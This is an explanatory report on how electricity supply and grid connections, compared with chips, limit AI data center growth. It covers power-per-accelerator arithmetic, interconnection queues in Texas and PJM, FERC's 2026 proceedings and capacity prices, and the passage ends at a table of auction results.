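# Electricity and Grid Capacity as a Limit on AI Computing, Compared with Chips

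## How an AI data center uses electricity, and why AI strategy first looked to chips

An AI data center is a building, or a group of neighboring buildings, full of specialized chips that companies use to train and run AI models. These chips, called accelerators, are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). They need electricity to compute, and cooling them takes additional electricity. Until about 2023, companies that wanted more AI computing worried mainly about getting accelerators. Since then, they have also had to wait for power, in many places for years. Whether chips or power limits AI computing more also matters outside the industry, because the best-known proposals for governing AI depend on controlling chips, as does the United States' effort to hold back AI development in China.

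News reports often confuse power with energy. Power is the rate at which a machine uses electricity, and energy is the amount it uses over some period. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, or a thousand megawatts (MW). Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the size of data centers from satellite images and permits, estimates in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* that this is enough for around a million US homes. A site that draws 1 GW for an hour uses one gigawatt-hour. At that rate, it would use 8,760 gigawatt-hours in a year, or 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). Epoch AI estimates that real sites draw 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance, but the builder still has to secure enough power for the maximum.

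IT power covers the servers and network equipment, while total site power also includes cooling, lighting and the losses in converting electricity from one voltage to another. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates total site power by multiplying IT power by about 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 for everyone else, unless evidence about a particular site suggests a different figure. A campus with 1,000 MW of IT power therefore needs roughly 1,200 to 1,400 MW in all, so two accurate accounts of the same campus can differ by roughly 200 to 400 MW if one gives IT power and the other gives total site power.

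### From the power plant to the chip

At the power plant, a transformer raises the voltage, often to hundreds of thousands of volts, to reduce losses in the transmission lines. Power is voltage times current, and the heat wasted in a wire grows with the square of the current, so for the same power, ten times the voltage means a tenth of the current and a hundredth of the waste. The lines carry the electricity to a substation, where transformers lower the voltage again. Large data centers have dedicated substations, according to *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023), a survey of the industry. From the substation, a central distributor feeds the cooling plant and the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. If the grid fails, batteries supply power for the first minutes, and then diesel generators take over. Before the electricity reaches the chips, power supplies convert it from alternating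 to direct current, and regulators beside each chip lower the voltage to around one volt.

Every link on this route has a maximum capacity, and the lowest one limits the whole site. A campus with a contract for a gigawatt of generation but a substation that can handle only 300 MW can draw only 300 MW until it gets more transformers. Grid operators also have to plan for how quickly a site's demand changes. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) points out that accelerators can raise and lower their demand rapidly and all together, so annual energy use and even peak load don't fully describe a site's effect on the grid.

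### How many accelerators a gigawatt runs

Less than half of a site's power reaches the accelerators. Epoch AI derives the share from the specifications of the GB200, a system made by the American chip designer NVIDIA. For each watt at the GPUs, the server as a whole draws 1.53 watts, since it also contains ordinary processors, storage and internal links. Network switches and management machines multiply that by 1.14, which gives the IT power. Cooling and electrical losses at full load bring in a further factor of 1.4:

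1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 ≈ 2.44

The accelerators' share is 1/2.44, or about 41 percent, which Epoch rounds to 40. By the same arithmetic, the rest of the server uses about 22 percent, the network about 9 percent, and cooling and other building overheads about 29 percent.

NVIDIA gives its Blackwell Ultra accelerator a maximum of 1,400 watts. Dividing by the 40 percent share gives the site power behind each one:

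1,400 W ÷ 0.40 = 3,500 W

1,000,000,000 W ÷ 3,500 W ≈ 286,000

A gigawatt of total site power runs about 286,000 Blackwell Ultras. If the gigawatt covers only IT power, the number is closer to 400,000.

This figure is rough, and other sources suggest a higher one. Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* puts GPUs' share of energy use at the largest cloud companies' sites at 50 to 60 percent, which would mean roughly 360,000 to 430,000 Blackwell Ultras per gigawatt. The gap is probably due partly to measuring energy over time rather than peak power, and partly to better cooling at those sites. Peak power is the safer basis for a question about grid capacity.

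NVIDIA's count for its newer generation, Rubin, is harder to reconcile with either. The company's specifications put 40,000 Rubin GPUs in a 100 MW facility, or 2,500 watts for each (NVIDIA). The GPU alone is reportedly rated at 2,300 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*. That would leave 200 watts per GPU for processors, switches and cooling, while Epoch's ratio implies about 3,300. NVIDIA's count is possible only if the GPUs run well below their maximum power or if the 100 MW excludes much of the site. Under Epoch's ratio, the same 100 MW would support about 17,000 GPUs.

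A gigawatt also doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of computing. NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra chip draws twice the power of a chip from the older Hopper generation but does two and a half times the work in calculations with 8-bit numbers, a gain of 25 percent per watt. It can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, which Hopper cannot, and then it does 275 percent more work per watt than Hopper does with 8-bit numbers. Much of the recent improvement in efficiency has come from using shorter numbers, so how much a company benefits depends on whether its models still work well with them.

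### How fast demand has grown

Data centers of all kinds used 416 TWh worldwide in 2024, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) data cited by Song and colleagues. That is an average draw of about 47 GW. The IEA's base case has consumption reaching 946 TWh in 2030, which works out to 15 percent growth a year. Steady growth at that rate would put 2025 consumption near 477 TWh, though this figure is interpolated rather than measured.

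AI has grown much faster than that. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW, roughly the peak demand of New York State. It multiplies the number of each type of chip by its rated power, then by 2.5 to account for everything around the chip. The 30 GW is therefore what the chips would draw if they all ran at full power at once. This total includes any chips still in warehouses, so it doesn't by itself show that anyone has supplied the electricity.

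Training runs are better documented, and they show where the growth comes from. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, came from a cluster that drew 22 MW. The Colossus data center in Memphis, where Elon Musk's company xAI trained Grok 3, had a peak capacity of about 150 MW. Both figures come from EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from the US electricity industry's research institute, which finds that the power behind the largest training runs has grown about 2.2-fold a year since 2018. Three rates account for this:

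power = computing ÷ (efficiency × duration)

The computing used for training has grown 4.2-fold a year, while hardware efficiency has improved by about 40 percent a year and training runs have lengthened by 25 to 50 percent a year. Together, these rates imply that the power used for training has grown 2.0- to 2.4-fold a year, a range that includes the growth EPRI observed. EPRI expects run lengths to grow more slowly, because runs already exceed 100 days and a company that trains for much longer risks falling behind its rivals. Computing that can't be spread over more time requires more power at once, so EPRI forecasts that single runs will draw 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and more than 4 GW by 2030.

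Axel Campos and Ben Cottier calculated in September 2026 that the record for IT power at a single site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing at a single site has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Together, these rates imply that the leading sites get about 40 percent more computing from each watt every year, in line with Epoch's separate estimate for AI hardware in general.

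The current record holder is Colossus 2, also in Memphis, which belongs to xAI's successor SpaceXAI. Epoch's newest count estimates its IT power at 1,246 MW, compared with an average draw of about 800 MW for the whole city of San Diego. Epoch's ranking of early November 2026 still had Colossus 2 at 946 MW, behind the campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic. Epoch expects only about 80 percent of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top two is less certain than the trend. The trend may not last, though. If the record kept doubling every ten months, it would pass 4 GW by mid-2028, but the largest site that Epoch's November ranking projected for then, a Microsoft campus in Wisconsin, should reach only about 2.3 GW. Epoch lists only projects already under construction, so a bigger one could still appear.

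### The smallest input sets the total

A simple rule connects electricity to the other things an AI company has to buy:

installed computing = the smallest of what the available chips, memory, powered buildings and money would each allow

Economists use the same form for any product whose inputs cannot replace one another. The input with the lowest limit is the binding constraint, and only adding more of that input would yield more computing. "Bottleneck" is a looser word for any input scarce enough to delay growth, and there can be several at once.

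Suppose a company has ordered enough processors for 300,000 Blackwell Ultras. Each Blackwell Ultra needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits in the same package as the processor, and the company's suppliers can deliver two million stacks, enough for 250,000. Its finished buildings have 700 MW of site power, enough for 200,000 at 3,500 watts each, and it has money for 400,000. The company will install 200,000 because power is the binding constraint. Another 50,000 processors would not raise that total, but another 175 MW would raise it to 250,000. Memory would then be the binding constraint, and more power would not help until more stacks arrived.

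The example shows why evidence of a shortage proves so little. The company would truthfully report a shortage of power today and a shortage of memory after one good year of construction, while its processor supplier could report a full order book throughout. The rule is also a simplification, because the inputs can partly replace one another. A company short of power can pay more for efficient accelerators and get more computing from the same connection. Location also matters, since spare megawatts in Texas cannot power chips that the law keeps in another country.

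Discussions of what limits AI computing usually set money aside early, perhaps too early. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists an August 2026 case study in which Campbell Hutcheson uses Anthropic's expansion to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. It also lists a June finding that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. These companies have room to borrow, but their spending would then depend on lenders' willingness to keep lending, so money could become a limit quite suddenly.

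### The chip-centered view and what unsettled it

The strategists who wrote about AI hardware between 2018 and 2022 had good reasons to begin with chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) place Tim Hwang, writing in 2018, among the first of them. Their paper, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the mature form of the argument. People can copy data, algorithms and trained models at almost no cost, whereas an advanced chip is a physical object that governments can detect, count and withhold, and it comes from very few suppliers. The paper's summary mentions electricity as a sign by which an outsider might notice a large cluster, but none of the twelve policy mechanisms listed there mentions it. The omission is understandable given the figures of the period. A 22 MW cluster was about the size of a typical new data center, which Pilz and Heim put at 20 MW,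 and they estimated that the world had between 225 and 1,100 sites of 10 to 100 MW. A company that had the chips could expect to find room for them and to buy the power they needed. Electricity was also cheap compared with the hardware, and still is. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, the 3,500 watts needed to run a Blackwell Ultra cost about $2,500 for a year of continuous use, while the chip itself costs tens of thousands of dollars.

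OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within about two years power had become a more serious limit on AI computing. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that the service grew from 50 million weekly users in 2023 to roughly a billion in June 2026. Training clusters grew too, and xAI's first Memphis cluster drew 5 percent of the local utility's peak demand. Pilz and Heim had warned as early as July 2023 that a lack of spare grid capacity was limiting data centers in several regions. A company that needs several hundred megawatts can rarely move into an existing building, so someone has to build the lines and substations first. Song and colleagues estimate that this takes 5 to 10 years, compared with 18 to 36 months for the data center itself. The main obstacle was getting a connection by a given date rather than the price of electricity, and a higher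 bid does not get a transmission line built much sooner. Money can still help, however. Ostrovsky expects that operators able to pay for chips will probably be able to pay for power, and cites a 140 MW data center that xAI brought online in 122 days by installing its own gas turbines. Analysts still disagree about whether power, chips or memory is now the scarcest input, and much of that disagreement depends on how many other companies can do what xAI did.

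## Connecting a data center to the grid

A company that wants grid power for a large data center applies to the local utility, which owns the wires and usually sells the electricity too. In much of the United States, the process also involves a regional grid operator, which runs the high-voltage network across one or more states. ERCOT covers most of Texas, and PJM, the largest, covers an area stretching from Chicago to New Jersey and North Carolina. Before the site can connect, engineers have to check whether the network can carry the extra demand. If it can't, the missing capacity has to be built and paid for.

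### A 500-megawatt request, step by step

A developer who wants 500 MW, enough for about 143,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra accelerators, submits an application that names a site, a maximum demand and the date by which the developer hopes to reach it. Kern (2026), in *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase*, reports that a 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, also requires applicants to prove that they control the site and to disclose any duplicate requests elsewhere in the state.

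Next comes the load study. Engineers take a computer model of the grid at its yearly peak, add 500 MW at the proposed location and look for lines or transformers that would overload. They also have to assume that any one line might fail. Suppose two lines serve an area, each able to carry 800 MW, and the area's demand peaks at 500 MW. With both lines working, there seems to be 1,100 MW to spare. If one fails, though, the other must carry everything, so the real headroom is much smaller:

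800 − 500 = 300 MW

Song and colleagues describe how operators usually calculate whether a new customer fits on the grid. Operators subtract the capacity they have already allocated from what the lines and substations can safely carry, then compare the result with the customer's maximum demand at the annual peak. If 300 MW is left, a 500 MW request is 200 MW too large. If an earlier applicant has reserved 250 MW of that headroom, only 50 MW remains, whether or not that applicant ever builds anything. A customer who agrees to cut back at the peak might fit within the existing network, but the standard calculation ignores that possibility.

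According to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026), PJM has proposed a 12-month study process that it says should be twice as fast as the current one, which implies that the studies now take about two years. After the studies, the developer receives a list of required upgrades with their estimated cost, and can accept it, ask for less power or withdraw.

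Who pays for the upgrades depends on the region. In Texas, Senate Bill 6 makes large customers pay for most of them. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) describes a formula proposed by the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), the grid operator for part of the central United States. Customers across the region would share the cost of upgrades for each new connection up to $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million, whichever is less, and the new customer would pay the rest. For a 500 MW data center, the per-megawatt limit would be $250 million, so the $25 million limit would apply. If the upgrades cost $200 million, the developer would pay $175 million.

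The $175 million would add only about 3 percent to the cost of construction, which Song and colleagues put at $10 million to $12 million per megawatt in the main US hubs, or $5 billion to $6 billion for this site. A developer with a customer waiting would willingly pay the extra 3 percent to connect sooner. Other electricity users have more reason to worry, because part of the cost can fall on them if the utility builds the upgrades and the data center never opens or uses much less power than forecast. National Law Review's *FERC Moves to Speed Interconnection of Data Centers and Other Large Loads* (2026) explains this risk. To try to prevent it, Ohio's regulators have since July 2025 required new data centers above 25 MW in the utility AEP Ohio's territory to pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they subscribe to for up to 12 years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NARUC's Tony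 Clark Guards State Rate Authority* (2026). A 500 MW customer there must pay for at least 425 MW even if it uses no power.

Once the parties have agreed on the upgrades, the utility or the developer orders the equipment. To run safely, the site needs large transformers and circuit breakers, which disconnect a line or transformer within a fraction of a second when something goes wrong. Average lead times for power cables and large transformers roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024, according to IEA figures that Song and colleagues cite. AI was only part of the reason, since electrification in general has raised demand for this equipment. A developer can save time by ordering transformers before the study is finished, but risks buying the wrong size or voltage.

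Building the grid upgrades can take longer than any other step. A new transmission line crosses many people's land and needs permits along its whole length. If the study calls for only a substation and a short connecting line, the utility may finish at about the same time as the building crews. If it calls for a new long-distance line, the line will be ready well after the data center, which usually takes 18 to 36 months to build.

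The last step is energization, when the utility and the developer test the connection and switch it on. Song and colleagues note that problems during testing can cause further delay. Some operators require proof that the site will stay connected through a brief dip in voltage, because suddenly losing hundreds of megawatts of demand can destabilize the grid. Texas already has such a rule, and PJM proposed one for large computing sites after an incident on July 22, 2026. Operators may also limit how quickly demand can change. Alberta's limit is 10 MW a minute, so a 500 MW site would need at least 50 minutes to go from zero to full load. Under Denmark's limit of 60 MW a minute, it would need at least eight minutes and 20 seconds. A site may also start with only part of its grid power. *Why American data centers can't plug in* (Works in Progress, 2026) reports that xAI's first Memphis data center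 could draw only 8 MW from the grid when it opened in 2024, and that its gas turbines supplied the rest.

Song and colleagues compare how long the whole process takes, from planning to connection, in some of the main data center hubs:

| Hub | Lead time (years) | Operating capacity (MW) | Planned capacity (MW) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Amsterdam | 10 | 850 | 250 |
| Tokyo | 10 | 1,200 | 1,705 |
| Virginia | 7 | 11,300 | 37,500 |
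| London | 7 | 1,290 | 1,300 |
| Frankfurt | 7 | 800 | 1,228 |
| Atlanta | 5 | 1,800 | 10,000 |
| Dallas | 2.5 | 1,800 | 10,000 |
| Mumbai | 2 | 750 | 998 |

If the studies take about two of the seven years in Virginia, which is in PJM's territory, about five remain for agreements, equipment and construction. This split is approximate because PJM designed its current process mainly for power plants and the two figures come from different sources. In Dallas, the whole wait is no longer than the data center's construction, so the general estimate of 5 to 10 years for grid work doesn't hold everywhere. The shorter wait helps explain why so many developers applied in Texas.

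### Power plants and data centers wait in separate queues

The wait of about five years that news reports often cite for connecting to the American grid is usually the wait for power plants, which supply electricity to the grid. Data centers draw electricity from it, and operators generally put them in a separate queue with different rules.

The records for power plants go back further. Works in Progress reports that the median plant waited less than 20 months for its connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Much of the wait is for studies and negotiation. For agreements signed in 2023, the median time from request to signature was 34.2 months. The 55-month and 34.2-month medians come from different groups of projects, so the difference between them isn't the exact time spent on construction. Developers withdrew 72 percent of the requests filed since 2000. Almost 40 percent of the withdrawals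 between 2020 and 2023 came just after the first full study, when applicants learned what the upgrades would cost.

Withdrawals cause further delay. When an applicant agrees to pay for a new line, engineers include that line in the model they use to study later applicants. If the applicant then withdraws and nobody builds the line, the later studies may be wrong and engineers have to redo them. Works in Progress describes a 242 MW wind farm that was already running when its upgrade bill rose from $33.5 million to $99 million after such a restudy.

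Nothing as complete exists for large loads. Song and colleagues' lead times are probably the best available comparison, but they cover whole regions and don't separate time spent on studies from time spent on construction or show how many applicants gave up. Better data may come from PJM, whose utilities began reporting their largest customers to a central registry on October 12, 2026, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. Any figure for the average wait for an American data center is an estimate until a few years of such records exist.

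Long waits to connect new power plants to the grid can also hold back data centers by contributing to a regional shortage of generation. A site may then lack power even when its lines and transformers are ready. Wires and generation are separate limits, and more of one does not make up for a lack of the other.

### Why 474 gigawatts of requests is not 474 gigawatts of demand

The queue of large loads waiting to connect to the Texas grid has grown more than sevenfold since the end of 2024. It was 63 GW then, according to *Why Texas Is Making Data Centers Wait* (McEntush, 2026), an essay for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It reached 438 GW by June 2026, according to *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process* (Walton, 2026). By late July it was 474 GW, about 90 percent of it for data centers, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott's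 data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026). The highest demand that ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, has ever served is a little over 90 GW.

Data centers account for about 427 GW of the Texas requests, roughly nine times the average draw of all the world's data centers in 2024. Works in Progress cites a projection, based on 2025 growth rates, that AI computing worldwide will need 100 GW in 2030, less than a quarter of what data centers have requested in Texas alone. Using all of the requested power would take about 122 million Blackwell Ultra accelerators.

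The number of projects also suggests that the queue overstates what will be built. ERCOT's audit covers 247 data centers that each want at least 75 MW and 214 that each want between 25 and 75 MW. The smaller ones can account for no more than about 16 GW in total. If the audit covers every data center in the queue, the 247 larger ones would average about 1.7 GW each, roughly the size of Colossus 2, and nobody expects Texas to get that many data centers of that size.

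Duplicate and speculative requests inflate the total. A developer with one customer may apply at four sites and build at whichever gets power first, so a need for 500 MW appears in the queue as 2,000 MW. Others apply with no customer, hoping to sell the site once it has a place in line. McEntush writes that developers routinely file for several sites and that many have never run a data center. His employer invests in AI companies and has an interest in faster approvals, but the officials in charge of the grid have also discounted the total. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's Public Utility Commission, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here," according to Kern. ERCOT's chief executive, Pablo Vegas, had said in April that ERCOT's forecast exceeded the growth he expected. ABC13 Houston's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* (2026) reports that Texas would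 have to more than quadruple its energy production in six years to meet the forecasts.

Even an honest request can overstate demand, because developers ask for the most they might ever need. A developer that requests 500 MW for a campus may take years to fill it with computers, so adding up these maximums gives a poor forecast of how much electricity the state will use, or when.

The 72 percent withdrawal rate for power plants may not apply to the Texas total, because it counts requests rather than megawatts and plant developers may have had quite different reasons for leaving. If 72 percent of the capacity did drop out, 133 GW would remain, still about one and a half times the Texas record. PJM's load forecast is a more useful comparison because planners have already tried to remove doubtful projects. It shows peak demand across PJM rising by 32 GW from 2024 to 2030, with data centers responsible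 for 30 GW. Growth on that scale would strain any grid, although it is a small fraction of the total in the Texas queue.

False requests reserve capacity that real projects need and use up engineers' time. Planners who take them seriously may also build lines for customers who never arrive. As the wait for a connection grows longer and less predictable, developers have more reason to file extra requests, which make the wait even longer.

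### Buildings without power, and homes without connections

In Santa Clara, California, finished data center buildings stood unused because the local grid could not yet power them. Song and colleagues attribute such cases to transformers and power lines taking longer to build than data centers. At the construction costs they give for the main US hubs, an idle 500 MW building ties up $5 billion to $6 billion. Borrowing that amount at 7 percent would cost the owner $350 million to $420 million a year in interest, about twice the $175 million upgrade bill in the SPP example.

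Song and colleagues count 11,300 MW of operating data centers in Virginia, several times as much as in any other hub they list, and another 37,500 MW planned. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, summarizes an independent forecast for the state legislature's audit commission in 2024. It found that Virginia's electricity demand could double within ten years if unconstrained, mainly because of data centers, and that even half of that growth would be difficult to supply. It also found that data centers were paying the full cost of their service under existing rates. New data centers could still add $14 to $37 a month to the generation and transmission costs of a typical household served by Dominion Energy, the main utility, because the whole region would need more costly infrastructure.

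A shortage of grid capacity in West London also affected housing developers. From 2022, some in Ealing, Hillingdon and Hounslow heard that they might have to wait until 2037 for an electricity connection, according to a London Assembly report cited by Marciniak. Data centers clustered along the M4 motorway contributed to the shortage, as did population growth and the switch to electric heating and cars. Britain allocated capacity at the time in the order that requests arrived, so a data center that applied early could hold capacity for years while finished homes waited.

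Amsterdam's wait is even longer, at ten years, and the city has paused new data centers because the grid has no room for them. Since January 2026, Dutch rules have given priority for grid connections to uses with a clear social purpose, such as housing, hospitals, schools and defense, so a commercial data center can fall behind a school that applied after it. Song and colleagues also list Denmark and Canada among the places that have stopped taking new applications, though the Canadian operator they refer to is Alberta's.

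### Deposits, readiness tests and group studies

Most reforms try to discourage speculative requests and let serious projects move ahead. Developers who lose a deposit when they withdraw are less likely to apply at four sites when they plan to use only one. A readiness test requires evidence such as ownership of the land. The older rule, "first come, first served", rewarded developers for applying as early as possible, even without a firm plan. Britain replaced it in 2025 with "first ready, first served", which lets a project with land, permits and a customer move ahead of one without them. Germany and Texas followed in 2026.

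Engineers can limit the effect of withdrawals by studying applicants as a group. Suppose five data centers need the same $100 million transmission line. If engineers study them one at a time, the first applicant may face the full $100 million and withdraw, leaving the next with the same bill. If engineers study all five together, each owes $20 million. If one withdraws, the others owe $25 million each, and the line is probably still worth building. In June 2026 the Texas commission approved the state's first group study of large loads, called Batch Zero, but Governor Greg Abbott then paused approvals of new large data centers while ERCOT carried out its audit.

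Works in Progress calls such reforms necessary but insufficient, noting that the backlog of plants kept growing after operators adopted them. It proposes auctions in which developers bid for places in a faster study. A developer who knows that a project has a customer and a good chance of getting permits would bid more than a speculator, while officials scoring applications might never learn these things. That is a good argument for auctions among power plants. Among large loads, however, an AI company could easily outbid a hospital or a housing association, and Dutch officials adopted their rules to prevent that. An auction works best where officials have already decided that the bidders' uses are equally deserving.

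These measures can shorten the studies and free capacity that speculators were holding, but they do not add lines or transformers. They will help most where the grid has room and false requests are the main obstacle, as may be true in parts of Texas. They would help less in Virginia, where taking a year off the studies would reduce the wait from about seven years to six.

### The federal proceeding

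The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates transmission between states and wholesale electricity sales. States regulate retail sales, the siting of power plants and the rates that ordinary customers pay. A large data center falls under both because it is a retail customer of its utility, which needs transmission service to supply it. FERC has long had a standard agreement for connecting power plants, which can require the owner to pay for upgrades in advance. But it had historically declined to regulate the connection of loads such as data centers, as Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* (2026) explains.

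In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to develop a national rule for loads of 20 MW or more. His proposal included standard studies and deposits, penalties for withdrawal, and a requirement that large loads pay the full cost of their network upgrades. It drew more than 3,500 pages of comments. The National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners, which represents state regulators, urged FERC to preserve state authority over retail service. Its executive director, former FERC commissioner Tony Clark, warned Congress in May 2026 of "a potential unprecedented assertion of federal jurisdiction," Broadband Breakfast reports. The law firm Balch & Bingham (2026) judged that a national rule risked serious constitutional and statutory challenges.

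FERC chose a narrower course. On June 18, 2026, it issued orders to six regional grid operators, finding provisionally that their rules for large loads appeared inadequate and telling them to justify those rules or propose new ones. The orders cover five subjects:

- applications and studies
- protection of other customers from upgrade costs
- data centers beside power plants or with generation of their own
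- service for customers who can reduce their demand
- the study of plants that serve nearby large loads

FERC's suggested definition of a large load covers only loads of at least 50 MW that connect above 69,000 volts, according to National Law Review's *FERC Show Cause Orders on Large Load Interconnection* (2026). The orders didn't change any rules by themselves. They also don't apply to ERCOT or to utilities outside the six regions, although FERC's chair, Laura Swett, has left open the possibility of a broader rule, according to Steptoe's *Accelerating grid access for large loads*.

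The legal dispute is about where transmission service ends and retail service begins. In its order to New England's grid operator, FERC claimed exclusive authority over how operators study transmission service for large loads, including whether that service requires new facilities, according to Mondaq's *FERC Launches Section 206 Proceeding Targeting ISO-NE’s Treatment Of Large Loads* (2026). FERC left retail rates and siting to the states. This claim is more cautious than the one in Wright's proposal and probably easier to defend in court, because FERC already regulates transmission service. A state could still object that a federal rule on studies effectively determines when its retail customers get power.

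FERC has since enforced the boundary against a grid operator. PJM wanted new large customers either to arrange additional generation or to accept being cut off first in a shortage. In October 2026, FERC rejected most of that plan, finding that it intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*), but it let PJM start the registry. Commissioner David Rosner said that data centers without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers, but that state regulators had to write the rules.

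A bill from Representative Greg Landsman of Ohio would move authority over retail electricity rates for most data centers above 50 MW from the states to FERC alone. In September 2026, the House voted 417 to 3 for a milder bill that would only have required states to consider making large loads pay their full costs, but Senate Democrats blocked it. Meanwhile, states have been setting their own terms, and by March 2026 utilities in 36 states had 77 special tariffs for large loads in force or awaiting approval.

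All six grid operators had filed their proposals with FERC by December 1, 2026, according to Holland & Knight. The proposals ask for deposits, evidence of readiness and contracts that make large customers pay for their upgrades, but they differ on how much those customers must pay and whether they must bring their own power supply. The Southwest Power Pool has asked FERC to suspend its case and then end it without imposing other rules. According to RMI, other parties have until mid-December to respond to filings that met FERC's extended deadline. They have longer where an operator has asked for more time.

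PJM's proposal would replace its three current full studies with a preliminary screening and one full study, covering data centers and power plants together. PJM has asked FERC to decide within 120 days, or by mid-March 2027. If FERC agrees, PJM expects to accept the first applications in late November 2027. A developer who applies for 500 MW then would get the result of a 12-month study around the end of 2028. If that study shows that a new transmission line is needed, the utility would then have to build it.

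## Peak demand and flexible use

A data center can wait years for a grid connection even though the lines and power plants around it stand partly idle for most of the year. In the typical US grid area, average demand is only 53 percent of peak demand, according to *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), a Duke University study of hourly records from 2016 to 2024. Grids can store only a little electricity, so spare output on a mild April night can't meet demand on a hot July afternoon. Utilities have to build for the hours of highest demand, and a data center that runs around the clock adds to demand in those hours.

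### How 85 hours can block a connection

Planners study this problem with a load-duration curve, which ranks the 8,760 hours of a year from highest demand to lowest. Suppose a region's plants and lines can serve exactly 10,000 MW, which is also its highest demand of the year, and a developer proposes a data center that will draw a constant 500 MW. Grouping the hours into six steps gives a rough version of the curve:

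| Hours in the year | Existing demand (MW) | Demand with data center (MW) | Excess over 10,000 MW |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 10,000 | 10,500 | 500 |
| 20 | 9,650 | 10,150 | 150 |
| 55 | 9,550 | 10,050 | 50 |
| 915 | 8,500 | 9,000 | 0 |
| 4,000 | 5,500 | 6,000 | 0 |
| 3,760 | 4,000 | 4,500 | 0 |

Average demand in this region is about 5,200 MW. If its plants never stopped for repairs, they could produce another 42 TWh a year, nearly ten times the 4.4 TWh the data center needs. But a utility that has to promise the data center its full 500 MW every hour must either refuse the connection or build capacity to cover a shortage that lasts 85 hours.

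The data center could instead agree to cut its use whenever the region would otherwise exceed 10,000 MW. Grid operators call such a cut curtailment. Over a year it would give up:

(10 × 500) + (20 × 150) + (55 × 50) = 10,750 MWh

10,750 ÷ (500 × 8,760) ≈ 0.25 percent

That is as much energy as the site would use in 21.5 hours at full power. But the site would have to shut down completely for only 10 hours, and it would keep at least 70 percent of its supply during the other 75.

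### Reserve margin and accredited capacity

A grid needs more capacity than its peak demand because some plants will be broken or short of fuel when the peak comes. The reserve margin is this extra capacity as a percentage of peak demand. A grid with a 10,000 MW peak and 12,000 MW of plants has a reserve margin of 20 percent. PJM has set a 20 percent target for the year starting in mid-2028, which it chose so that a lack of capacity would force it to cut off customers on only about one day in ten years.

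Installed capacity is the most that a plant can produce. Accredited capacity is the part of it that planners count on when the risk of a shortage is greatest. A solar farm may produce nothing on a winter evening, so its accredited capacity is far below its installed capacity. PJM also accredits demand response, in which customers promise to cut their electricity use in return for payment. For its December 2025 auction, PJM raised the accredited capacity of a promised 100 MW cut from 69 MW to 92 MW, after extending the hours in which customers must be available and changing how it calculates their winter peak (PJM, 2025). Accredited demand response rose from 5,531 MW in the previous auction to 7,299 MW in this one, although customers offered slightly smaller cuts.

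On average, PJM now credits its resources with about 78 percent of their installed capacity. This explains an odd feature of its accounts, which show a requirement below the peak that it is meant to cover. For 2028/29, PJM wants 156,013 MW of accredited capacity, or 0.94 MW for each megawatt of forecast peak demand. The forecast peak is therefore about 166,000 MW:

166,000 × 1.20 × 0.783 ≈ 156,000 MW

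By the same ratio, a data center that draws 500 MW through the peak adds 470 MW to the accredited capacity that PJM needs.

### The price of capacity

PJM buys most of its accredited capacity in auctions. Plant owners name the lowest price they would take for being available during a future year, and companies that offer demand response do the same. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first, and all the accepted sellers normally receive the same price. They earn separate payments for the electricity they produce. In the seven delivery years up to 2024/25, the price ranged from about $29 to $165 per megawatt of accredited capacity per day. The most recent results come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026):

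| Delivery year | Price ($ per MW-day) | Target reserve margin (%) | Margin secured (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2024/25 | 28.92 | 17.7 | 20.4 |
| 2025/26 | 269.92 | 17.8 | 18.5 |
| 2026/27 | 329.17 (cap) | 18.6 | 18.9 |
| 2027/28 | 333.44 (cap) | 20.0 | 14.9 |
| 2028/29 | 325.00 (cap) | 20.0 | 14.7 |

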